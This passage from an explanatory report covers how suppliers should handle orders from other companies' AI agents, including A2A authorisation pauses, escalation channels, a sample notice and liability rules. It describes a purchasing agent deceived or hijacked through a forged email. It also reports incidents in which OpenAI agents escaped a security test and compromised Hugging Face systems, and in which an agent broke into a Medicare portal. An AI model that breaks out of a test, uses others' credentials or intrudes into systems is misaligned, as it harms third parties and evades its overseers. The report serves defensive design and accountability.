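The marketing firm could most easily give its warning by replying to the hotel group's agent. The GDPR doesn't specify whether telling the agent counts as informing the hotel group.

In American agency law, section 5.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* makes a notification to an agent effective as notice to the principal if the agent has actual or apparent authority to receive it. This doesn't apply if the sender knows, or has reason to know, that the agent is acting adversely to the principal. For example, a supplier can notify a company of a late delivery by telling its purchasing clerk, but not of a suspicion that the clerk is stealing from the company.

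By analogy, the hotel group's agent could probably receive an "out of stock" message for the group. Whether it could also receive a warning about its own behaviour is less clear. A deceived agent may not count as "acting adversely", because the Restatement reserves that for an agent who intends to serve only itself or someone else. But if the supplier suspects that an outsider is controlling the agent, it can't reasonably rely on the agent to deliver the warning.

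Because the Restatement treats software as a tool, section 5.02 probably doesn't apply directly. Section 15 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act fits better. Unless the parties agree otherwise, a company receives an electronic record when the record enters a system that the company has designated or uses for records of that type. The system must be able to process the record, and the company must be able to retrieve it from there. The record counts as received even if no individual knows it has arrived. The hotel group could still argue that it uses its agent to receive order confirmations, not fraud warnings.

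A legally effective notice may still not reach the overseer if the agent records only "order rejected" and tries another supplier. The supplier should reply to the agent to create a record, and separately contact a person.

### How A2A passes a request for approval along

In-task authorisation is the only A2A procedure that can lead from the called agent to a person. It pauses a task to wait for an approval or a credential. If the calling agent is itself working for another agent, it can pause that agent's task too.

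Suppose an events company is running a conference at one of the hotels. Its agent asks the hotel group's agent for drums, and the hotel group's agent orders them from the supplier. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the exchange could go like this:

1. The events company's agent asks for twenty drums at a temporary depot. The hotel group's agent opens a task, which can be called the events task.
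2. The hotel group's agent sends the order on to the supplier's agent, which opens a second task, the supply task.
3. The supplier's agent doesn't recognise the depot. It changes the supply task to "authorisation required" and explains what it needs. It must include this explanation unless the companies have settled the details in another way.
4. The hotel group's agent can't give the approval, so it changes the events task to "authorisation required" as well and passes on the explanation.
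5. The events company's agent alerts a manager, who approves the delivery.
6. The supplier receives the approval through a separate secure channel, such as its own login page.
7. The supplier's agent resumes the supply task. It doesn't have to wait for another message from the hotel group's agent.

The separate channel in step 6 is the default. Companies can agree to send approvals through the A2A conversation instead, but every agent along the way may then see them. The specification recommends making a credential sent this way usable only by the agent that requested it, and encrypting sensitive content so that only that agent can read it.

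Because of step 7, the hotel group's agent might not find out when the drums ship. The specification advises it to keep a connection open, register an address for updates or check the task regularly. While the supply task is paused, the supplier's agent should accept messages about the task so that the hotel group's agent can correct the address or decline the request.

In this example, the request reaches a person at the wrong company. The events manager can confirm that the depot exists but can't commit the hotel group to paying for twenty drums. The supplier should state whose approval it needs, for example "a manager at the hotel group must approve this delivery".

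### Where the request may never reach a person

The A2A specification allows the client, the calling side, to resolve the request for authorisation itself or to contact "another human, agent, or service". If the hotel group's agent already holds a suitable token, it can conform to A2A by supplying the token, and the drums can ship without anyone at the hotel group hearing of the pause. It would also conform if it asked a second agent that reads the same mailbox, and that agent might approve the order because of the same forged email.

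A draft passage that AGNTCY quotes leaves the scope of an approval to the called agent's software, the issuer of the credential or an extension. It forbids agents to treat the pause itself as permission, or to assume that a credential they obtained during the pause covers later messages on the same task. If the hotel group approves twenty drums and its agent then writes "make it forty", the supplier needs a new approval unless the companies have agreed otherwise.

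Software can make it more likely that a person decides. AGNTCY's access-control system can halt an action and send a prompt to a registered device, showing the calling agent, the agent being called and the tool requested. AGNTCY suggests connecting these prompts to A2A's pauses, so the approver sees both the original goal and the specific action. The supplier can't install this on the hotel group's side, though, and a manager who taps "approve" without reading adds little protection.

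a2aproject's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026) applies OpenID for Verifiable Presentations, a standard for presenting digital credentials, to these pauses. In principle, a supplier could also use such a credential to check who gave an approval. The extension is experimental, and its developers warn that they may still make incompatible changes.

### Channels that bypass the calling agent

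The supplier's best way to reach an existing customer is to call the phone number in its customer file. The hotel group gave the supplier that number before the suspicious order arrived, so whoever forged the email is unlikely to control it.

A stranger's contact details are harder to find. The signature-agent card has an optional contacts field, but perhaps few companies publish one. A2A's sample agent card identifies the provider only by organisation name and web address, and the calling agent may not have such a card.

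Many companies publish a "security.txt" file at a fixed address on their website. The internet standard RFC 9116 requires the file to include a contact for reporting security problems and an expiry date. The people who answer may know nothing about purchasing, but they can usually find the colleague who does.

If the supplier can't identify the caller, it can write to the abuse desk of the company that hosts the caller's server or registered its domain. The abuse desk can pass on a complaint or suspend the service, but it usually doesn't know who oversees the agent. Suspending a whole server is excessive for one odd order from an honest company.

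The AI model's provider may be able to do more. If an order carries OpenAI's signature, OpenAI can probably find the account behind it and stop the agent. But an order signed by the hotel group doesn't reveal which model its agent uses. If the group runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers, the model's developer can't see or stop the agent. Privacy law or the provider's contracts may also prevent it from telling the supplier who the customer is.

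Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026) propose a more direct channel in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*. The paper covers the licensing of nuclear reactors in the United States, where applicants and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission exchange thousands of technical questions and answers. Under their proposal, both sides' agents would publish an A2A card with an address for "human-oversight escalations".

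The proposal also gives "authorisation required" a stricter meaning. Before an agent takes a legally binding step, such as submitting an application, it must send a person a summary of the planned action. The task can't finish until an authorised person signs with a cryptographic key. If that person refuses, the task fails and the reason goes on record.

Dave and colleagues have demonstrated the protocol only in a pilot. Their setting is also much easier than the supplier's, because the regulator and the applicant know each other and use a neutral host that records every message. But an A2A extension could copy the escalation address without the rest of the protocol. The address would help only if a person monitored it, since an agent could also answer messages sent there.

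| Channel | Best used for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the customer file | Existing customers | Doesn't exist for strangers |
| Contact in a card or security.txt file | Companies whose domain the supplier has confirmed | May reach a general mailbox |
| Abuse desk of a host or registrar | Callers that seem malicious or hide their identity | Doesn't know the overseer |
| Model or platform provider | Agents that sign under the provider's address | Often can't be identified from the order |
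| Escalation address in an agent card | Agents in a scheme that requires one | Only a proposal |

### A sample notice

A notice to the hotel group might look like this:

```
To:      The person responsible for the Hotel Group purchasing agent
From:    Order desk, Chemical Supplier
Subject: Order on hold, please have a person check it (ref. 5206)

At 09:14 UTC on 7 October 2026, we received an order signed under
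https://agents.hotelgroup.example. We have not shipped anything.

Why we held it: the order is for a delivery address that we have
not used before.

What we do not know: whether your company approved the order.

Please check:
- whether a person at your company approved this address
- whether your agent has sent similar orders to other suppliers

To reply, call the number on your last invoice from us and quote 5206. This message contains no links. We will not ask for a password or a key. We will reject the order if we do not hear from you by 17:00 UTC on 8 October.

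For your technical staff:
Task: 3c80...e2    Key: Hq7x...2Lw
```

The supplier doesn't accuse anybody in the notice, because it only knows that the signature is valid and the address is new. The question about other suppliers may be the most useful part, because only the hotel group can check all its agent's orders, and it may still have time to cancel one.

The overseer has good reason to distrust such a message, since the trouble started with a forged email. An attacker could send a fake notice such as "your agent has been hacked, log in here to stop it". The overseer can look up the task number in the agent's log, but an attacker who has broken into the agent may know that number too. Calling the supplier on a phone number from an old invoice is a better check. If the notice is fake, the overseer still reaches the real supplier and loses only a little time.

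A fake notice could also lead the hotel group to switch off an agent that is working properly. The overseer can instead pause only the restricted orders until the supplier confirms the notice.

The notice must also reach a mailbox that the purchasing agent doesn't manage. Otherwise the agent might file it, answer it or treat it as a new instruction.

### How long it took to reach someone in two incidents

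There seem to be no published figures on how quickly companies answer notices about agents' requests. Two incidents in 2026 give some indirect evidence of where delays arise, though both were intrusions by OpenAI's agents rather than requests from one company's agent to another's.

The agents that escaped from OpenAI's security test compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

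OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. It found the connection on 20 July, a day after a separate alert on its own systems. Its staff discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere and reported them to Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July (Fortune, 2026).

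The two companies had therefore been in touch three days before OpenAI found the connection. They found it by comparing exact details, which is a good reason to include the task number and key in a notice. A signed order also gives the supplier a web address to start from. Hugging Face had no such help, because the agents were using other people's credentials.

An earlier warning had reached people at OpenAI but hadn't stopped the activity. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. A notice may achieve just as little if it reaches someone who doesn't understand its significance or can't stop the agent. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate, who may pause an activity and who coordinates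 notices to affected companies.

The second incident involved the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into the portal and retrieved data that wasn't public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

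| Event | Date in eastern Australia | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June (18 June in UTC) | |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The agency's cybersecurity team sees the email | 11 September | About 36 hours |
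| The team confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 4 days |

Most of the delay came before OpenAI sent anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company for that delay and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account first, but later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that links to the company's statement.

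The supplier might make the same mistake if it waits until it knows whether the hotel group's email was forged. It can send a short notice when it holds the order and add details later.

The choice of channel also delayed the warning. OpenAI wrote to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, which the agency's staff checked once a day. According to Information Age, the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the incident only nine days after the email. Even 36 hours is too long when an agent may be placing orders every few minutes. The supplier should also phone, and if nobody answers the email, it should assume the warning has not been received.

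### When a notice can do harm

If every supplier reports every odd order, overseers will stop reading the reports. In the earlier invented example, 2% of orders for new addresses are unauthorised. An overseer who spends five minutes on each of 100 notices about such orders would work for more than eight hours to find two unauthorised ones. That much work might be reasonable for orders of explosives precursors, but not for orders of detergent.

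The supplier can reduce the burden by choosing a channel based on the possible damage and by combining related notices. If the hotel group's forty agents all send the same bad order, the overseer needs one message listing the forty task numbers.

| What happened | Whom the supplier tells |
|---|---|
| The postcode is missing or the product is out of stock | The calling agent |
| Detergent is on hold because the address is new | The calling agent, with a weekly summary to the hotel group |
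| A restricted product is on hold because nobody has confirmed the address | The overseer, by phone and email the same day |
| The supplier has shipped an order that it now thinks was unauthorised | The overseer, by phone at once |

A notice can also disclose too much. An order for twenty drums shows what the hotel group buys and where it has the goods delivered. If the group rents its agent from a software company, the published contact may belong to that company, so an outsider may read the notice. A notice may also name an employee who did nothing wrong. The sample notice therefore leaves out the product, the quantity and the delivery address. The hotel group can look these up with the task number, which is of little use to an outsider. The supplier can give the rest by phone once it knows whom it is talking to.

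The most serious risk is that the notice alerts a criminal. If someone at the hotel group, possibly the overseer, is buying the chemical to make a bomb, a detailed notice gives them a chance to hide the evidence or use another supplier.

The law bars some companies from sending such a warning. Under the EU's money-laundering directive, a bank that reports a suspicious payment to the authorities generally may not tell the customer about the report. The ban would still apply if the customer's agent had requested the payment, so a bank shouldn't let its own agent explain freely why a payment is on hold. A chemical supplier isn't normally subject to this directive, but laws against obstructing an investigation may apply to it.

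If the supplier has reasonable grounds to suspect that the drums are for illegal explosives, it should report the order to the authorities before contacting the customer, and ask them what it may tell the customer. If it only doubts the address, it can phone the hotel group to ask whether the address is one of its sites. The supplier asks every customer this about a new address, so the call doesn't reveal any suspicion.

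## Who bears the loss when a bad request is carried out

Suppose the supplier ships twenty drums of the restricted product, worth €8,000, to the address in the forged email before phoning the hotel group. One drum leaks there, and the fumes put a neighbour in hospital, leaving her with medical bills and lost wages. Who pays for the drums depends mostly on the two companies' contract and the law on attributing orders. The neighbour has no contract with either company, so she has to rely on the law of negligence or defective products.

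A human buyer could bear part of the loss. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who is allowed to spend $100 on a delivery, spends $150, and has to pay the extra $50. An AI agent has no money, so a company, an insurer or the neighbour has to bear the loss.

### How a recommended check becomes an expected one

A company is negligent if it harms someone by failing to take reasonable care. Negligence law has no list of required checks. After the harm, a court asks what a careful company would have done in the same position.

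The neighbour's lawyer could point to Singapore's advice on human approval and to A2A's authentication rule. Both are evidence that people in the industry knew about the danger and had a way to address it, though neither is law. Once one supplier loses such a case, insurers and other suppliers' lawyers are likely to treat the check as a minimum.

Lawmakers rely on potential liability to make companies more careful. *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of a bill on AI and liability, describes it as a direct financial incentive to invest in safety, testing and monitoring.

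### The neighbour's claim against the supplier

In American and English law, the neighbour has to establish duty, breach, causation and damage. Most European civil codes have similar requirements under other names.

Duty is probably the easiest element to prove. California's general rule makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property, and a company that handles dangerous chemicals can foresee injuries to strangers. The supplier has only a weak argument that the forger's crime caused the harm if its own carelessness was failing to guard against exactly that kind of crime.

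The neighbour can start with the chemicals law, Regulation 2019/1148, to show breach. If the product is a restricted explosives precursor, the supplier had to verify the buyer again because the address was new. In many US states, breaking a safety statute can itself establish a breach of duty, and German law has a similar rule. But these rules usually cover only the kind of harm the statute aims to prevent. The regulation is about home-made explosives, so a court might not apply it to fumes.

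Without a statute, American courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947. A company is careless if it omits a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 1,000 orders like this one injures somebody, at a cost of €200,000. The expected harm is €200 per order. The €15 phone call from the earlier example, which catches nine out of ten bad orders, would prevent €180 of it, so the supplier would struggle to justify not calling.

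Causation depends on which check the supplier skipped. If the hotel group's deceived agent signed the order, checking the signature would not have stopped the delivery. The neighbour would have to show that another check, such as a call to the hotel group, would have stopped it.

The neighbour's injury clearly counts as damage, but purely financial losses often don't. If the drums had simply disappeared, American and English courts would mostly leave the €8,000 to contract law.

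The hotel group may also be at fault for letting its agent act on unverified emails. Suppose a court sets the damages at €100,000 and assigns 70% of the fault to the supplier and 30% to the hotel group. In some places the neighbour can collect the full €100,000 from the supplier. The supplier then has to recover €30,000 from the hotel group and bears the risk that the group can't pay.

### Whether skipping a signature check is already careless

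The supplier could argue that a careful company may wait for the final version of Web Bot Auth, which is still a draft. The 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that this isn't a complete defence. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Only one tug line supplied radios to its crews at the time. The court held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available device.

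A radio was useful as soon as a tug had one, because the weather reports were already on the air, but a signature check helps the supplier only with callers that sign their requests. Suppose forged orders cause €20,000 of harm a year, spread evenly over the supplier's customers, and the check costs €5,000 a year. If every customer signs and the supplier refuses unsigned orders in their names, the check could prevent most of the harm. If only one customer in ten signs, it can prevent at most about €2,000, less than the check costs. The argument for breach therefore grows stronger as more companies sign, whether or not the IETF finishes the draft.

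No court seems to have ruled yet on who bears the loss when an agent carries out a bad request. A supplier is in the weakest position if a customer has agreed to sign every order and the supplier doesn't check the signatures. A supplier that doesn't check strangers' signatures has a much better defence, especially if it limits what strangers can order. Accepting orders without any authentication would be hard to defend, since the A2A protocol requires authentication.

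### Blaming the agent

The supplier can't escape liability in California by saying that its agent decided to ship the drums. Since 1 January 2026, Civil Code section 1714.46, enacted by AB 316, has barred any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously.

Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and made the airline pay a passenger $812.02. The California Senate Rules Committee, which cites the case, knew of no defendant who had won with this argument.

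The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow. The neighbour still has to prove her case, and the supplier can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". Business groups had feared that the bill would exclude such evidence, but an amendment clarified that it doesn't. The supplier can therefore blame the hotel group for supervising its agent badly. It presumably can't assign a share of the fault to the agent itself, because the agent is neither a person nor an entity.

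### Two proposals for dividing the blame

In June 2026, Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposed that courts use the agent's log to classify the particular step that caused the harm. A court would ask four questions:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated scope and permissions?
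4. Was the step high-risk, for example because it was irreversible or affected other people, and did the agent take it without confirmation?

If the agent took an unauthorised step that served its assigned goal, Yao compares it to an independent contractor. A client usually isn't liable for a contractor's methods, so responsibility would move to the developer or deployer that left the agent unconstrained. If the agent pursued a goal nobody gave it, Yao compares it to an employee who abandons the job for private business, and would hold the developer strictly liable.

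In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and overnight the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would treat the sponsorship as an unauthorised way of pursuing an authorised goal, so the man wouldn't automatically be liable.

The hotel order looks similar, because buying chemicals is a way to keep the hotels stocked. But the hotel group deployed the agent itself, so Yao's approach would at most let it share the loss with the developer. The questions also apply to the supplier's agent, which took an irreversible step when it shipped the drums. Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard would require confirmation before such a step.

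A drawback of the contractor comparison is that a company could reduce its liability by giving vaguer instructions and supervising less. Yao's proposal partly addresses this by letting courts hold users responsible for autonomy they knowingly granted, but no court has adopted it. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the proposal against real judgments, and that evidence will be more complicated when several agents are involved.

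Burgess (2026) proposes a "Downstream Principle" in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*. Under this principle, a receiving agent is responsible for what it accepts because it can choose whether to accept it. This is a theory of causation, not law. The supplier could have refused the order, but courts can hold both companies responsible. If receivers bore every loss, senders such as hotel groups would have little reason to protect their agents from forged emails.

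### When the agent itself counts as a defective product

In the EU, the neighbour may not need to prove carelessness. Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't at fault. It treats software and AI systems as products, even when customers use them as a cloud service, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

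The drums aren't defective, so the claim would be that the supplier's ordering agent is. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity when they decide this. It is still open to argument whether an agent is defective because it can accept a false order as real.

The manufacturer is the company that developed the agent or sells it under its own brand, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The directive also covers companies that develop a product for their own use, so a supplier that built its own agent could be liable as its manufacturer. A contract clause can't remove this liability to the victim, and an attacker's involvement doesn't reduce it.

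But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for harm such as injury, damage to property that isn't used purely for professional purposes, or loss of non-professional data. Neither company can use it to recover the €8,000. The directive also applies only to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, so an agent already in use by then generally stays under the old rules.

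That date is also the deadline for EU countries to put the directive into national law, and many will miss it. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished about two months beforehand. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria's government still had no bill in parliament five days before the deadline. In a country that misses the deadline, the neighbour generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. She has to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

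The EU has no equivalent for negligence claims. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gap with a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are divided over reviving such rules. Italy has gone ahead alone, and since 30 September people harmed by AI there have been able to use a rebuttable presumption of causation and sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

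### What a contract can and can't settle

The two companies can agree in advance who pays for an unauthorised order. Some banks have done this with their customers. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes Wells Fargo's terms, in force since 24 November 2026, which treat every transaction by a customer's agent as authorised and disclaim any duty to monitor agents. Chase's terms, which apply from January 2027, treat the agent's instructions as the customer's own.

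Terms like these give the receiving company little reason to look for fraud. A hotel group with some bargaining power should reject them. It could instead accept responsibility for signed orders within agreed limits and leave the supplier with the loss on any others.

A contract between the hotel group and the supplier doesn't bind the neighbour, who can still sue both companies. The group can promise to reimburse the supplier for her claim, but that protects the supplier only if the group can pay. Many countries also restrict clauses that exclude liability for negligently injuring people.

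Insurance can cover some of the gap. Yao mentions an AI liability policy for small businesses that Munich Re's subsidiary HSB introduced in March 2026. Meta's shopping agent comes with free cover of up to $1,000 per claim, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. That would cover little of the cost of twenty drums.

### How American law treats unauthorised bank transfers

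American banks have long had to deal with payment orders that look genuine but that nobody at the customer approved. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted, decides who pays. It mainly covers business transfers. New York's version of section 4A-202, published as *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025) by the New York State Senate, and section 4A-203 lead to these questions:

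1. Did the customer authorise the order, or does agency law bind the customer to it? If so, the customer pays.
2. If not, had the bank and the customer agreed on a security procedure? If they hadn't, the bank bears the loss.
3. Was the procedure commercially reasonable? If it wasn't, the bank bears the loss.
4. Can the bank prove that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and the customer's recorded restrictions? If so, the order counts as the customer's.
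5. Can the customer prove that the order didn't come through anyone it had entrusted with payments, or through its own systems or information? If so, the loss goes back to the bank, under *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, New York's section 4A-203.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Security procedure*, requiring orders to come from a known email address, IP address or phone number doesn't by itself count as a security procedure.

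A judge decides whether a procedure is commercially reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, the size, type and frequency of its usual orders, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves took more than half a million dollars from a builder's account in a series of transfers. The bank's software had flagged the transfers as unusual, but nobody acted on the warnings. An appeals court held that the bank's procedure wasn't commercially reasonable.

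A customer that refuses better protection can have to bear the loss from a fraudulent transfer. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), a company had declined its bank's system that required two employees to approve each transfer. Thieves then sent $440,000 abroad, and the court ruled that the company had to bear the loss.

The supplier and the hotel group could copy most of this:

| Bank-transfer rule | Equivalent for the hotel group's orders |
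|---|---|
| An agreed security procedure | A signature over the whole order, quantity limits and a phone call about new addresses |
| Commercial reasonableness | A comparison with what similar suppliers and buyers do |
| Compliance with the customer's restrictions | An order system that enforces the hotel group's limits |
| Proof by the bank | Records of each check |
| A way for the customer to shift the loss back | Proof that nobody got in through the hotel group's agent, mailbox or keys |

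The second row is the hardest to copy, because few companies yet check agents' orders in comparable ways. A contract also lacks one of the statute's protections. Banks and customers mostly can't change the statutory rules by agreement, whereas a powerful supplier could leave the reasonableness test out of its contract. The bank rules only decide who loses the money, so they wouldn't help the neighbour.

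Strangers fit the model poorly because they haven't agreed on a procedure and have no usual pattern of orders. The supplier could publish terms and treat each order as acceptance, but the agent accepting them would be the one whose authority is in doubt. The banks' rules, which depend on an existing customer, don't cover strangers either. Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that JPMorgan Chase doesn't let outside agents act in customers' accounts. The supplier is safer relying on the limits it already sets for unknown callers.

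### Three versions of the hotel order

Suppose the two companies have no contract term that allocates the loss.

In the first version, the supplier makes no checks. The forger sends an unsigned order in the hotel group's name, although the group normally signs its orders. The hotel group owes nothing because it neither sent the order nor did anything to suggest that it had.

In the second case, the forged email deceives the hotel group's agent, which signs the order. The supplier verifies the signature but doesn't check whether the agent is authorised to order twenty drums for a new address. Both companies have arguments about whether the order should be attributed to the hotel group. If a court borrowed the bank model, *Patco* would support the hotel group's position, because the supplier ignored an obvious anomaly.

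In the third, an attacker takes over the agent and uses it to persuade a hotel manager that the group has rented a new, staffed warehouse. The supplier verifies the signature and the order limits. It also calls the manager, who proves his identity, explains the intended use and approves the delivery. The manager's own approval binds the group if buying supplies is part of his job.

| Facts | Who loses the €8,000? | Can the neighbour recover from the supplier? |
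|---|---|---|
| No check | The supplier. Settled | Probably. The negligence test is settled, but applying it to agents' orders is argument |
| Signature checked, authority not | Either company. Argument | Possibly, with the hotel group sharing the fault. Argument |
| Every check passed by a hijacked agent | The hotel group. Largely settled | Probably not in negligence. No liability without breach is settled, but whether these checks were enough is argument |

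In the third version, the neighbour would probably do better to sue the hotel group for failing to secure its agent. In the EU, she could also claim against the agent's manufacturer if the takeover exploited a defect. Neither claim would be certain to succeed.

### Which records to keep, and for how long

The outcome in each version depends on what the supplier can prove:

| Record | What it helps to prove | Minimum period |
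|---|---|---|
| The full order, its signature and the public key | Who signed what | No rule specific to signatures; German law requires businesses to keep commercial letters, including orders, for six years |
| The result of each automatic check | Whether the supplier followed its procedure | Six months for the logs of high-risk systems under the AI Act, once those rules apply; otherwise no general rule |
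| The buyer's identity and intended use | Whether the supplier met the chemicals law | 18 months for restricted explosives precursors |
| A note of the call to the hotel group | Whether a person approved the address | No general rule |
| Warnings, refusals and notices | What the supplier knew, and when | No general rule |

The supplier should save a copy of the public key, because the hotel group will eventually remove the key from its directory. If other agents passed the order along, the record should also show each handoff. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) recommends one entry per handoff.

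The minimum periods for keeping records may be too short for a lawsuit. Under the EU's product liability directive, the neighbour has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, enough to bring the claim. The outer limit is ten years, or 25 for injuries that take a long time to appear. These deadlines don't require a supplier to keep records, but one that deletes everything after 18 months may have no evidence left to defend itself with.

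Missing records can also count against a company. Under Germany's new act, courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and if the defendant doesn't comply, they will presume that the product was defective. They can also order third parties to disclose evidence, so the hotel group might have to produce its agent's logs even if nobody has sued it. In the United States, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit.

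Under the GDPR, the supplier may keep personal data only for a specific purpose and no longer than that purpose requires. Defending legal claims is a valid purpose, and the supplier can refuse a request to delete data it needs to defend a claim. But a remote chance of being sued doesn't justify keeping every customer's passport scan for 25 years. After the 18 months, the supplier could delete the document number and keep a note of who carried out the check, when, and with what result.
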